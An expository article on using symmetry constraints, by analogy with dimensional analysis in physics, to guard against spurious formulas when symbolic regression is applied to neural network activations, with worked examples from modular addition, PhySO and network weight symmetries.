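# Symmetry constraints in place of units when searching for formulas in neural network activations

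## Why formula searches over activations produce false matches

Each unit in a neural network combines the numbers it receives into a new number, called its activation. When the network has to choose among a fixed set of answers, its last layer gives each answer a score, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit is selected. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation exactly, for as many inputs as they like, but interpreting the numbers is harder. One approach is to look for a short formula that reproduces them. For example, if a unit's activation equals cos(3x) for every input x, that formula partly explains the unit. But a program that tries enough formulas will also find spurious ones, which are short and fit the sampled data but do not describe what the network computes. Knowledge of a task's symmetries may help guard against them.

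### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is the automated search for a short mathematical expression that fits data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a form that somebody has already chosen, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches over the form, as Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*. The user supplies a library of operators, such as addition, multiplication, powers or sine, and the program builds candidate formulas from these operators, the input variables and placeholders for constants.

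The program represents each candidate formula as a tree. In θ₁·θ₀^(x·x), the top node is a multiplication, with the constant θ₁ on one branch and a power on the other. The power has θ₀ as its base and x·x as its exponent. This tree has seven nodes, a common measure of a formula's length. The program then fits each tree's constants by looking for the values that bring the formula closest to the data.

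Many programs evolve a population of formulas, dropping the bad ones and mutating or recombining the rest. Others list every formula up to some length. Both need a rule for balancing accuracy against length, because accuracy alone favours ever longer formulas. A polynomial with enough coefficients, for example, passes exactly through any set of points. The usual tool is the Pareto front, a list of the most accurate formula found at each length. Desmond objects that it doesn't specify how much an extra node should improve accuracy to justify including it. PySR, a popular evolutionary program, picks the formula where the logarithm of the error falls most steeply per added node. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) describe this rule in the paper on *SymTorch*, their tool for running PySR on parts of a network.

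The seven-node tree above comes from a test that Desmond reports. Six programs received 100,000 noiseless points from an undisclosed function of one variable, the bell curve of the normal distribution. An exhaustive search found it at seven nodes, with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989, very nearly 1/√e and 1/√(2π). One evolutionary program found a needlessly long version with eleven nodes. The other four returned only approximate formulas, and a user with only that output would have had no sign that the programs had missed the exact one.

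A formula for a network can relate different quantities. It can express one unit's activation as a function of the network's inputs. It can also express one activation in terms of others, as in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026). That paper builds a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which some modules only move numbers from place to place and other, small modules do the arithmetic, typically on two numbers each. It then runs PySR on each arithmetic module separately. With only two inputs, the search is small enough for PySR to find exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂. A formula can also give the logits as a function of the inputs, which describes the network's behaviour but does not explain its inner workings.

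### How many matches chance supplies

Suppose a program tests N candidate formulas that are unrelated to the network, and each has one chance in 2ᵇ of passing the test for a match. On average, N/2ᵇ of them pass. The number b measures the strictness of the test in bits. For a single number, a 12-bit match means landing in the right one of 4,096 equal slices of the range. One million candidates tested at 12 bits therefore give about 244 false matches on average. A million candidates is a realistic number, since *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,083,803 distinct formulas of up to twelve nodes with one variable and six operators. For a million candidates, the average drops to about one false match per search at 20 bits and about one per thousand searches at 30 bits.

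In a famous case from physics, Friedrich Lenz pointed out in 1951 that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, then measured at 1836.12 ± 0.05, coincides with 6π⁵. In *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) calculated how easily such matches arise by chance. They formed 134,456 expressions by combining three constants from a list of 14 with two operations from a list of seven. The results cover about 86% of all three-digit numbers (10.0 to 99.9), so a three-digit match is almost no evidence for a formula, but they cover only 1.2% of five-digit numbers such as 1836.1. Better measurement has since put the mass ratio at 1836.15267245, which differs from 6π⁵ by about 46,000 times the new measurement's stated uncertainty.

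The average number of accidental matches, N/2ᵇ, holds even if the candidates resemble one another, but resemblance makes the matches cluster, because when one formula matches by accident, its near-copies tend to match too. The average also depends on other assumptions, and real searches violate all of them to some degree.

Most values of wrong formulas crowd together among smaller numbers. If they were spread evenly over the range, 134,456 expressions would hit each of the 90,000 five-digit numbers about one and a half times, but they cover only 1.2% of them. Odrzywolek (2020), in *Criteria for the numerical constant recognition*, found similar crowding and fitted a curve P to it. The expected number of accidental matches is then roughly 2σ·P(z)·N, where σ is the uncertainty of the target z and N is the number of formulas tried. By his curve, a target near 1 matches nearly sixty times as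 many formulas as a target near 1836 at the same relative precision. He advises stopping once the number of distinct formulas tried reaches one divided by the relative error. At 12 bits that is 4,096 formulas, so a match found by searching a million is little evidence that the formula is right.

The estimate also requires N to be the number of distinct functions. Kronberger and colleagues give the example of x(x + θ) and θx + x², which are different expression trees for the same function. Counting both would overstate the risk of a false match.

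Fitted constants have a larger effect in the opposite direction, because the estimate assumes that each formula was complete before anyone looked at the target. A constant that can take a thousand distinguishable values turns one formula into up to a thousand candidates. Choosing which activations go into the formula also multiplies the candidates, because a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 possible pairs.

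Agreement between a formula and an activation on thousands of sampled inputs would add thousands of bits to b only if the values were unrelated. Where activations and formulas both vary smoothly, a curve that fits at ten well-spread inputs will mostly fit in between, so the extra points add little. The accepted fits are often loose, too. A formula that explains 95% of the variance still has a typical error of 22% of the activation's standard deviation, so each independent value contributes about 2.2 bits. If six such values fix the shape of the curve, the match provides roughly 13 bits, and some of those only reflect the fitting of the constants.

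### Stricter tests and their limits

Requiring a closer fit helps only up to a point, because the activations are exact but the network usually just approximates the rule it has learned. Physics does not have this difficulty in the same form. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) trained networks on data from known physics formulas, and their outputs had errors between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ of the function's typical size, or between 10 and 17 bits of precision per value. A threshold much stricter than this would reject the right formula along with the accidental matches.

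What one can do is keep honest accounts. Udrescu and Tegmark's program ranks formulas by description length,

log₂ N + λ · log₂ max(1, ε/ε_d),

where N is the formula's place in the list of everything tried so far, ε its typical error and ε_d a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. A formula that turns up after a million tries starts with a debt of 20 bits and has to earn it back through smaller errors. This is the chance estimate in another form, since N/2ᵇ equals one exactly when b equals log₂ N. With λ set to the number of data points, the second term counts the error bits in full; the program uses the square root of that number, in order to favour simpler formulas.

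The more formulas a search tests, the more are likely to match by chance, a problem statisticians call multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. A BERT language model with random weights has learned nothing, yet over 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its main directions of variation correlate "significantly" with whether the review is favourable. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Holding the risk of any false match at 5% over a million candidates requires each match to be good enough that it would occur by chance only once in 20 million tries, which is about 24 bits of evidence.

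Fresh data are another source of bits. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) searches for programs that generate number sequences, and certifies a program only if it is shorter than the data it accounts for and also predicts terms set aside before the search. Testing the 244 accidental matches from above against new values that supply another 12 bits would leave an average of 0.06. New values supply far fewer bits if their inputs lie between the old ones on a smooth curve.

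None of this helps with false matches that are not accidents. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They then listed every part of the network that computes XOR without error when run alone. There were 85, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average. More test inputs of the same kind would rule out few of them. According to *Dead Salmons*, restricting the class of allowed explanations helps when the data leave many open, but when the network contains several mechanisms that would each suffice, one has to intervene on the activations and watch what changes. A symmetry constraint restricts the class of explanations, so it should help with accidental matches and do much less about redundant mechanisms.

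### Symmetries

In physics, units rule out most formulas that would match the data only by chance, before anyone tests them. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) gives the example of arcsin(0.169·e^(−3.142m + w)) as a proposed expression for an energy, which is invalid because it adds a mass m to a velocity w. Activations have no units, so a formula can add any of them to any other. The question is whether known symmetries can rule out chance matches instead.

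To define a symmetry, we start with a set of reversible transformations. For example, swapping two inputs turns (a, b) into (b, a), and swapping again restores the original. The swap and the transformation that does nothing form a closed set, meaning that applying any two members in sequence has the same effect as applying one member. Mathematicians call such a set a group, and the way its members transform inputs, activations or outputs is called a group action. The rotations of an arrow in the plane form a larger group. A turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 40 is a turn of 70, and every turn can be reversed.

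A function f is invariant under the action if transforming the input does not change the output, so that f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g. The sum a + b is invariant under swapping a and b, and the length of an arrow is invariant under rotation. A function is equivariant if transforming the input changes the output in a prescribed way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the g on the right is a matching transformation of the outputs. Doubling an arrow is equivariant under rotation because rotating the arrow before or after doubling it gives the same result. The difference a − b is equivariant under the swap, with a change of sign as the matching transformation. The expression a + 2b is neither invariant nor equivariant under the swap.

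The orbit of a point is the set of points that the transformations can reach from it. The orbit of an arrow's tip under rotation is a circle. Under the swap, the orbit of (2, 5) contains (2, 5) and (5, 2), while the orbit of (3, 3) contains only (3, 3). An invariant function has a single value on each orbit, which makes the idea attractive for a formula search. Udrescu and Tegmark already use one case of this idea. If adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ leaves the function unchanged, their program replaces the two variables with their difference, which leaves one fewer variable in the search.

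### The modular addition task

Addition modulo p is a small task whose symmetries one can write down completely. The residues are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock face, where p = 12, five hours after nine is two. The network receives two residues a and b as bare labels, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3, and it must output (a + b) mod p. It has one logit for each possible answer and is right when the correct answer has the largest logit. With p = 7 there are 49 input pairs and 343 logits in all. A formula for one unit is then a function of a and b that has to match 49 values, and there are no other inputs on which to test it.

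In addition modulo p, with p = 7, the correct answer for a pair (a, b) doesn't change when a and b are swapped, or when some k is added to a and subtracted from b. The second action sorts the 49 pairs into seven orbits of seven, one for each answer. Adding k to a alone shifts the correct answer by k, so the answer is equivariant under that shift. All three are task symmetries, meaning transformations of inputs and outputs that preserve the correct answers. These symmetries are properties of addition. To get all 49 pairs right, a network only needs to make the correct logit the largest for each pair, and that requirement alone imposes no symmetry on the sizes of the other logits or on internal activations.

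## Dimensional analysis as a symmetry constraint

Units also constrain formulas through a symmetry. Switching from metres to centimetres changes the numbers but not the objects measured, so a correct law must still hold with the new numbers. Checking a formula's units is a way of checking that no such change would make it false.

### A change of units is a group action

Every unit in mechanics is a product of powers of kilograms, metres and seconds. A joule, for example, is 1 kg·m²/s², so an energy has the powers 1, 2 and −2. Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, use these powers to write a change of units as a group action. Suppose the new units of mass, length and time are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ times as large as the old ones. A quantity x with powers u₁, u₂ and u₃ then becomes

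λ·x = λ₁^(−u₁) · λ₂^(−u₂) · λ₃^(−u₃) · x.

Switching from kilograms to grams and from metres to centimetres corresponds to λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01, so 2.9 joules becomes 2.9 × 10⁷ g·cm²/s². These rescalings form a group.

A law f that predicts one quantity from others is valid in all units if f(λ·x) = λ·f(x). Villar and colleagues call this property units equivariance.

The familiar rules about units follow from the requirement that changing units only multiplies a formula's output by a constant. If a formula adds a mass m in kilograms to a velocity w, switching to grams turns m + w into 1000m + w, which is not a fixed multiple of m + w. The sine of a length x fails too, because switching from metres to centimetres turns sin(x) into sin(100x), which is not a fixed multiple of sin(x). Products meet the requirement, since rescaling each factor by a constant rescales the whole product by a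 constant. So a valid formula may add only quantities with the same units, and may apply sines, exponentials or logarithms only to pure numbers.

A program that checks these rules at each node of the expression tree is slightly stricter than the symmetry requires. If x₁ and x₂ are lengths, log x₁ − log x₂ has the same value in all units, but the program rejects it for taking the logarithm of a length. The search loses little, because log(x₁/x₂) is the same function and passes.

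### The Buckingham Pi theorem

Edgar Buckingham showed in 1914 that this symmetry lets one rewrite a law relating n quantities, whose units involve k independent dimensions, as a relation between n − k dimensionless quantities. In a law relating three velocities, length and time count as one independent dimension because they appear only in the combination length/time, so k is 1 and two dimensionless ratios remain.

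A change of units multiplies each quantity by a factor, so it adds a fixed amount to the quantity's logarithm. In the n-dimensional space of logarithms, changes of units therefore move a point along k independent directions. The points reachable from a given point form its orbit, and they all describe the same physical situation. A law can depend only on the orbit, which takes n − k numbers to specify. These numbers are the invariants of the rescaling group.

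A pendulum gives a worked example. The quantities are its period T, its mass m, its length L and the gravitational acceleration g, in m/s². A product Tᵃ·mᵇ·Lᶜ·gᵈ is dimensionless if the powers of each base unit add up to zero:

- kilograms: b = 0
- metres: c + d = 0
- seconds: a − 2d = 0

Setting d = 1 gives a = 2 and c = −1, so the product is gT²/L. With four quantities and three dimensions there is only one independent dimensionless quantity, and a law about a single number can only fix its value. Hence gT²/L is constant, or

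T = C·√(L/g).

We can therefore conclude that the period does not depend on the mass without measuring a pendulum or solving an equation of motion. The units do not determine the constant C, which is 2π for small swings. For large swings, the period also depends on the starting angle θ₀. This angle is already dimensionless, so there are two dimensionless quantities and T = √(L/g)·φ(θ₀), where φ is some function of one variable. A search then only has to find φ instead of a function of four variables (m, L, g and θ₀).

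Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi*, point out that the theorem fixes the number of dimensionless quantities but not which ones to use, since their products and powers are dimensionless too. They use data to look for the combinations that best predict the output.

### Why units guard so well

Units are good at ruling out spurious formulas because they remove whole variables, a program can check them on every part of an unfinished formula, and they hold by definition.

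Removing variables can greatly shrink the search. The gravitational force between two bodies depends on nine inputs (the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates), and dimensional analysis leaves six. Villar and colleagues studied a smaller problem, the energy of a weight that swings on a spring. They built candidate terms by multiplying powers of nine quantities, such as the weight's mass and the spring's length. Their limits on the exponents allowed 187,500 products, of which only 286 were dimensionless. This reduces the choices for each term by a factor of about 656, or 9.4 bits. The correct formula has five terms when multiplied out, so units reduce the choice of terms by about 47 bits in total. A regression on the 286 products recovered the formula, in one version from only 128 examples. When they added 500 randomly chosen products with units, the regressions no longer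 found the right coefficients, and the mean squared error on new data was ten times worse. They did not try all 187,500 products because that would have taken too much computation.

A program can check the units of a formula part by part because rescaling multiplies every part of a valid formula by a definite factor, which gives each part its own units. If m and w have different units, the program can discard m + w as soon as it writes it, along with every formula that would continue from it. Swap symmetry can't be checked this way, because swapping a and b leaves a + b unchanged even though it changes each part.

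These two advantages partly conflict. If a program first converts all the inputs of the gravitation problem into dimensionless ratios, it has fewer variables. But it can then add any ratio to any other, so it may propose m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁, a ratio of masses minus a ratio of positions. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* argues for keeping the original units for this reason. With those units, the program can add lengths only to lengths, and squared lengths only to squared lengths.

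The third advantage is that nobody has to establish the symmetry by experiment. It is a passive symmetry, because changing units changes only how a quantity is written down. A formula that violates it is wrong however well it fits the data, and the symmetry still holds far from that data. Villar and colleagues trained two neural networks of equal size to predict the motion of a double pendulum with springs, one from ordinary inputs and one from dimensionless ones. On test data resembling the training data, their relative errors were 0.0055 and 0.0061, respectively. When the researchers multiplied every input whose units include kilograms by a random factor between 3 and 7, the ordinary network's error rose to 0.367 and the dimensionless network's to 0.0089.

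What holds by definition is only that the complete law is equivariant, and the list of quantities may be incomplete. Around 1900 Max Planck was looking for the intensity of the light that a perfectly black body emits at wavelength λ and temperature T. Besides these two, the known ingredients were the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k_B. These four quantities involve four independent dimensions, so no dimensionless combination exists, and the only formula with the right units is

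C·c·k_B·T/λ⁴.

With C = 2 it matches the measurements at long wavelengths, but it fails at short ones. Planck's formula replaces C with 2x/(eˣ − 1), where x = hc/(λk_BT) contains a new constant of nature, h. A search that checks units and doesn't include h among its constants will reject the right formula. Villar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover such a missing constant.

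Even the number of independent dimensions can involve judgement. In a model of vegetation in dry regions, the same group measured water in litres and distances in metres and treated the two units as independent, although a litre can be expressed in cubic metres. This left 12 dimensionless quantities instead of 13. The extra reduction is legitimate because nothing in that model converts water volumes into distances, which can't be known from the definitions of the units alone.

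### PhySO

*Physical Symbolic Optimization* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) describes PhySO, a program that checks units while it writes a formula. A recurrent neural network proposes the symbols one at a time, keeping a memory of the earlier ones. It writes each operator before its arguments, so v₀ + x/t becomes +, v₀, /, x, t.

Before the network chooses each symbol, the program works out what units the next position requires and sets the probability of every unsuitable symbol to zero. Suppose v₀ is a velocity, x a length and t a time. Once the network has written + and v₀, whatever it adds must also be a velocity. If it continues with / and x, the divisor must be a time, so the program allows t but not a logarithm. Some positions have no requirement yet. For example, the left factor of a product can have any units, because the program can then constrain the right factor to make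 up for them.

When a formula is complete, the program fits its constants and scores its accuracy, then trains the network on the best 5% of each batch. A separate rule limits the length of formulas, and in the early rounds the program discards about 90% of them because they reach that limit before their units balance. The network therefore also receives the required units as an input, and it gradually learns to write formulas that can be completed within the limit.

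The longer paper on PhySO, *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, uses a toy case to illustrate how much a units check shrinks the search. The task is to write a velocity with five symbols, using +, /, cos, v₀, x and t. According to the paper, the check reduces 268 expressions to 6. A full count gives more than six valid ones, since (x + x)/t, x/(t + t) and x/(x/v₀) are velocities as well as v₀ + x/t and its variants, so the figures are better taken as a guide to scale than as exact counts.

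The main test used 116 equations from the Feynman benchmark, which draws mostly on Richard Feynman's physics lectures. PhySO received 10,000 data points per equation and could try up to a million formulas. On noiseless data, it recovered exactly the right formula 58.5% of the time. Deep Symbolic Regression (DSR), a similar program that doesn't use units, scored about 42%.

The paper gives several caveats about this comparison. DSR's score comes from an earlier publication that mixed in results from another benchmark, with a share of about 5%. If that share is a weight, DSR's score on the Feynman equations alone must lie between 39% and 44%, so the mixing cannot explain the gap. DSR was also limited to half a million formulas. According to the paper, this mattered little because PhySO usually found the answer well before its limit or not at all. A program called uDSR, which combines five search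 techniques and does not use units, scored higher than PhySO on noiseless data, so units were not necessary for a high score. With 10% noise, PhySO recovered over 53% of the formulas and uDSR 10.7%.

A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of units better, because it switches parts of one program on and off. It used six formulas, most of them from astrophysics, with five runs each:

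| Version of the program | Exact recovery |
|---|---|
| Random symbols, no units | 23% |
| Random symbols, units check | 37% |
| Neural network, no units | 37% |
| Neural network, units check | 63% |
| Neural network that also receives the required units, units check | 100% |

Blocking invalid symbols helped on average, but it hurt in one case. Random search found a formula for the density of dark matter haloes in all five runs without blocking and in only one run with it. According to the paper, a rule this restrictive can slow down the search when the problem is simple. So removing wrong formulas from the search space doesn't guarantee that a given program will find the right one sooner.

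### Constants with free units

In the Feynman benchmark, the inputs include constants of nature, such as the speed of light, with their units. The constants that PhySO could fit were dimensionless. Both conditions matter because fitted constants with arbitrary units can make almost any formula dimensionally valid.

Austel, Cornelio and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization*, explain this with Newton's law of gravitation. Suppose a search has the two masses m₁ and m₂, their distance r and the force F, and may attach a constant to every term. With suitable units for the constants, the check accepts both

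F = h₁·m₁m₂/r² and F = h₂·m₁/m₂ + h₃·m₂r.

The second formula is nonsense, but its units are consistent if h₂ has units of force and h₃ has the units needed to convert m₂r to a force. If every term can have such a constant, they write, dimensional analysis "conveys essentially no information".

In terms of symmetry, a constant with units changes when the units change, so it can cancel whatever multiplier the rest of its term picks up. This works inside functions too. Given any formula f(x₁, x₂) for a quantity y, one can write

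y = θ₀·f(x₁/θ₁, x₂/θ₂),

where each θ has the units of the variable that it accompanies. Every argument of f is then a pure number, and the formula passes the check whatever f is.

Forbidding constants from having units is too strict. The units of force include seconds, but those of mass and distance don't, so every formula for gravitational force fails, including Newton's, unless the gravitational constant G is supplied as an input. Udrescu and Tegmark give their program both the value and the units of G, so it cannot discover G. In their own experiments, Austel and colleagues let constants have units but allowed only one constant per formula. The nonsense formula then fails, because one constant cannot correct the units of both terms. However, a formula with a single term, such as h·m₁/m₂, still passes whatever its exponents, and only the data can rule it out.

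PhySO normally requires the user to state the units of each constant. When those units are unknown, *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* proposes giving the program one constant with the units of each variable and one with the units of the output, which it can combine as needed. For an ideal gas, PhySO found that the pressure P equals C·nT/V, with C built from four of these constants, and so recovered the gas constant and its units.

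This comes close to reopening the loophole, since the program now has all the constants that y = θ₀·f(x₁/θ₁, x₂/θ₂) requires. The preference for short formulas guards against this. Dividing a variable by its constant takes two extra symbols, so the units check makes nonsensical formulas longer instead of excluding them. The paper reports success on five textbook formulas but notes that problems of this kind are usually harder. Any symmetry that replaces units for activations faces the same difficulty. Someone has to decide how the fitted constants transform before the search begins, because otherwise they can be given whatever transformation makes a formula satisfy the constraint.

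### Recovering dimensionless quantities from data

All these methods need a table of units, which activations do not have. Valorani (2026), in *The Algebra of Units*, tries to recover the dimensionless quantities from measurements alone. His example is a compressor with five measured quantities: flow rate Q, specific head H (the pressure rise divided by the density), rotational speed N, diameter D and the speed of sound a. They involve two dimensions, length and time, so there should be three dimensionless quantities.

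The method relies on the logarithms used above to count orbits. Valorani groups the measurements so that all dimensionless quantities are constant within a group and only the physical scale varies. Within a group, the logarithms can vary only in the directions that a change of units would produce. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary, identifies two such directions. The three directions without variation give the exponents of the dimensionless quantities. A search over whole-number exponents then turns them into readable formulas, such as Q/(ND³) and ND/a. On 16,000 synthetic measurements, the method recovered the correct quantities to numerical precision.

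The paper describes this as discovery without prior physics, but with k independent dimensions, the method requires data for each operating condition at k + 1 or more scales, varied independently, and a label on every measurement identifying its condition. The user also has to specify reference variables, here N and D, to pick out the familiar quantities from the many equivalent ones.

The labels are the hardest part to supply. Keeping ND/a constant while changing the speed and size of a real compressor requires changing the speed of sound too, by using another gas or temperature. An experimenter probably couldn't choose the right gas or temperature without already knowing that ND/a has to stay constant. Synthetic data avoid this problem because their creator can fix the dimensionless quantities in advance. The logarithms also require positive numbers, and many activations are zero or negative.

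## Which symmetries of a network resemble a choice of units

Activations have no units, but one can often change a network's weights in ways that alter its activations but not its output for any input. This is much like switching from metres to centimetres. Whether such a change helps to reject spurious formulas depends on what it does to a formula, and some changes don't help at all.

### Passive and active symmetries

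*Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction in physics between passive and active symmetries to machine learning. A passive symmetry arises from a choice about how to write the data down, such as the units or the direction of the coordinate axes, so it is exact and holds by definition. An active symmetry is a regularity in how the system itself behaves. It has to be established by observation, and an experiment could refute it.

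The formal definition starts from the possible states x of some system and two ways, Φ₁ and Φ₂, of turning a state into a list of numbers. If both lists contain everything needed to describe the state, there is a reversible conversion β between them, with

Φ₂(x) = β(Φ₁(x)) for every state x.

These conversions are the passive symmetries. They change the list z but not the state x it describes. An active symmetry changes the state itself and keeps the way of writing states down fixed. It holds if a property F, computed from z, satisfies F(g·z) = g·F(z). Both kinds of symmetry lead to equations of this form, so one can't tell them apart from the equation alone.

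Units are a clear case of a passive symmetry, because changing them only converts one list of numbers into another. Rotation is less clear, because turning a protein molecule by 30 degrees gives the same new coordinates as turning the axes by −30 degrees. The way the protein folds can't depend on the choice of axes, but it could depend on the molecule's orientation in the laboratory, because gravity might affect the folding. The two rotations are equivalent only if everything relevant, including gravity, turns with the molecule.

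A model that respects a passive symmetry therefore needs every relevant quantity among its inputs. Villar and colleagues trained models of a double pendulum with springs, using only quantities that do not depend on the direction of the axes. One version received the direction of gravity as an input. Another started with an unknown vector in its place and learned it together with the weights. The learned vector was within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity, and the predictions were nearly as good as the first version's. In a network, the next layer's weights have the same role as gravity, since changing the activations leaves the output the same only if those weights change too.

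### Changes that the next layer can undo

A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(2x − 1) and the next layer multiplies h by 3. If we multiply the incoming weight and the bias by ten, the activation becomes ReLU(20x − 10) = 10h. If we also reduce the outgoing weight to 0.3, the next layer still receives 3h. This works for any positive factor, and each neuron can have its own. Reordering the neurons also leaves the output unchanged if we reorder the next layer's weights to match.

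Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes are possible for different activation functions. An activation function σ is the rule, such as ReLU, that turns each neuron's sum into its activation. For a layer of n neurons, the intertwiner group consists of all invertible n × n matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

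σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every list z of n sums.

In words, mixing the sums with A before applying σ has the same effect as mixing the activations with B afterwards. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of B then cancels the change. The group depends heavily on σ:

| Activation function | Allowed changes to the sums | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None, σ(z) = z | Any invertible matrix | The same matrix |
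| Sigmoid, eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) | Reordering | The same reordering |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | The same reordering and rescaling |
| Bell curve, proportional to e^(−z²/2) | Reordering and changes of sign | Reordering only |
| Power, zᵈ with d > 1 | Reordering and nonzero rescaling | The same reordering, with each factor raised to the power d |

These changes are passive if the object of study is the function from inputs to outputs. Two sets of weights related by such a change are then two ways of writing the same function, and the conversion between them follows from algebra. A researcher describing one particular set of weights could reasonably treat a neuron's scale as a property of those weights.

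To test the theory, Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer ReLU network that classifies small photographs and multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for 50 more passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy with a matrix from the ReLU intertwiner group than with a random rotation, which the next layer's weights cannot cancel.

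Where there is no activation function, one may change basis by replacing the n activations with any n independent weighted sums of them. The rest of the architecture can restrict which changes are possible. For example, a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so both must undergo the same change.

Whether a layer permits a change of basis also affects what a formula search should target. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many neurons in image networks respond to a recognisable concept, then rotated the activations and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU, the number fell. After they removed that ReLU and retrained the network, rotation no longer reduced the number, and in another network without a final activation function the number rose. These two networks had far fewer interpretable neurons before rotation, so the comparison is imperfect,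 but the results fit the table. A ReLU singles out individual neurons, which makes a single activation a sensible target for a formula search, whereas in a layer with a free basis a single activation is an arbitrary direction.

Intertwiner groups do not account for all the differences between separately trained networks. When the same researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling of neurons at the join, the combined network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. With an unrestricted linear map at the join, it lost almost no accuracy. So a formula that holds in one network may fail in another trained separately, even after someone has matched the neurons and their scales.

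### Networks with spare neurons

A network can also compute the same function with more neurons than it needs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study this in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* for networks with one hidden layer between the inputs and the outputs. They prove that a broad class of changes that preserve the function affects the activations only by adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons' responses. For example, a neuron with outgoing weight 3 can become two identical neurons with outgoing weights 1 and 2. One can also add a neuron with outgoing weight zero, or a pair of identical neurons whose outgoing weights cancel.

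For ReLU networks, they also give an exact test of whether such changes connect two networks. It groups the neurons that switch on or off at the same boundary in the space of inputs. For each boundary, one computes

β = Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖·aⱼ,

where wⱼ contains neuron j's incoming weights and bias, ‖wⱼ‖ is its length and aⱼ contains the outgoing weights. Multiplying wⱼ by ten and dividing aⱼ by ten leaves β the same, and so does splitting a neuron in two. The changes connect two networks exactly when the networks agree on β at every boundary and on the part of the function that has no kinks. At a boundary with β = 0, the output has no kink, but the neurons there can still have large activations.

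A search may find an exact formula for the activation of a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, even though the neuron does not affect the output. No constraint on the formula's form can rule out this kind of spurious formula. Detecting it requires inspecting the outgoing weights or intervening on the neuron.

Spare neurons also affect comparisons between inputs. Researchers often measure how similarly a network treats two inputs by taking the inner product of their activation vectors, multiplying each neuron's two activations and adding up the results. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same solution to XOR but whose tables of inner products are almost uncorrelated. In ReLU networks, given ten inputs in general position in nine or more dimensions, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation between the network's table and any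 chosen reference table arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the function.

Training may remove some of this freedom. Weight decay, a common technique, penalises the sum of the squared weights, and Godfrey and colleagues note that it reduces the scaling symmetry. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have lengths u and v, rescaling it by c changes its penalty to c²u² + v²/c², which is smallest when the two rescaled lengths are equal. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the total penalty determines the whole table of inner products, however many neurons there are. They don't claim that their list of changes covers every way two networks can compute the same function.

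### Task symmetries are active

Unlike a change of units, swapping the addends in modular addition changes the input, for example from (2, 5) to (5, 2). A network can answer both correctly even if a neuron responds differently to them. Symmetry under the swap is therefore an empirical claim about the network, which a single pair can refute. Adding k to one addend is also an active transformation, because it replaces the input with another one.

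Villar and colleagues point out that writing a law in terms of invariants can sometimes turn an active symmetry into a passive one, because nothing could then violate it. Network designers can do something similar. If a network assigns one vector to each residue and passes on only the sum of the two addends' vectors, the later layers receive no information about the addends' order, so swapping the addends cannot change any activation in those layers. In a network without such a design, someone has to check whether the activations have this symmetry.

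### Periodicity

Periodicity is harder to classify. In addition modulo 7, the numbers 4 and 11 represent the same residue. Writing residues as 0 to 6 or as 7 to 13 is a choice of representation, and adding 7 converts one into the other. Adding 1 would change the residue itself. Periodicity is therefore passive by the formal definition above.

A change of units, however, gives new numbers that one can put into a formula and compare with measurements. Nobody can give the network the number 11, because its only input labels are 0 to 6. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the seven residues. The formula h = a fits perfectly but violates periodicity, because replacing a with a + 7 changes its value. The formula h = a mod 7 respects periodicity and has the same value as h = a on every input that exists, so no experiment on the network could favour one formula over the other.

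More generally, any seven values can be repeated to make a periodic function, so requiring periodicity excludes some formulas but no function on the residues. If the library of operators has no remainder operation, the search will reject h = a even though it describes this neuron exactly, whereas a formula that violates units is actually wrong.

The requirement can still be useful, especially for constants. Suppose a neuron's activation is cos(2πa/7). The expression cos(0.9a) matches it to within 0.012 on all seven residues, because 2π/7 is about 0.898. But cos(0.9a) does not have period 7, so it is excluded. The only frequencies allowed are 2πk/7 with k a whole number, and on the residues these give three different cosines apart from the constant one. The search then chooses from this short list instead of fitting a frequency freely.

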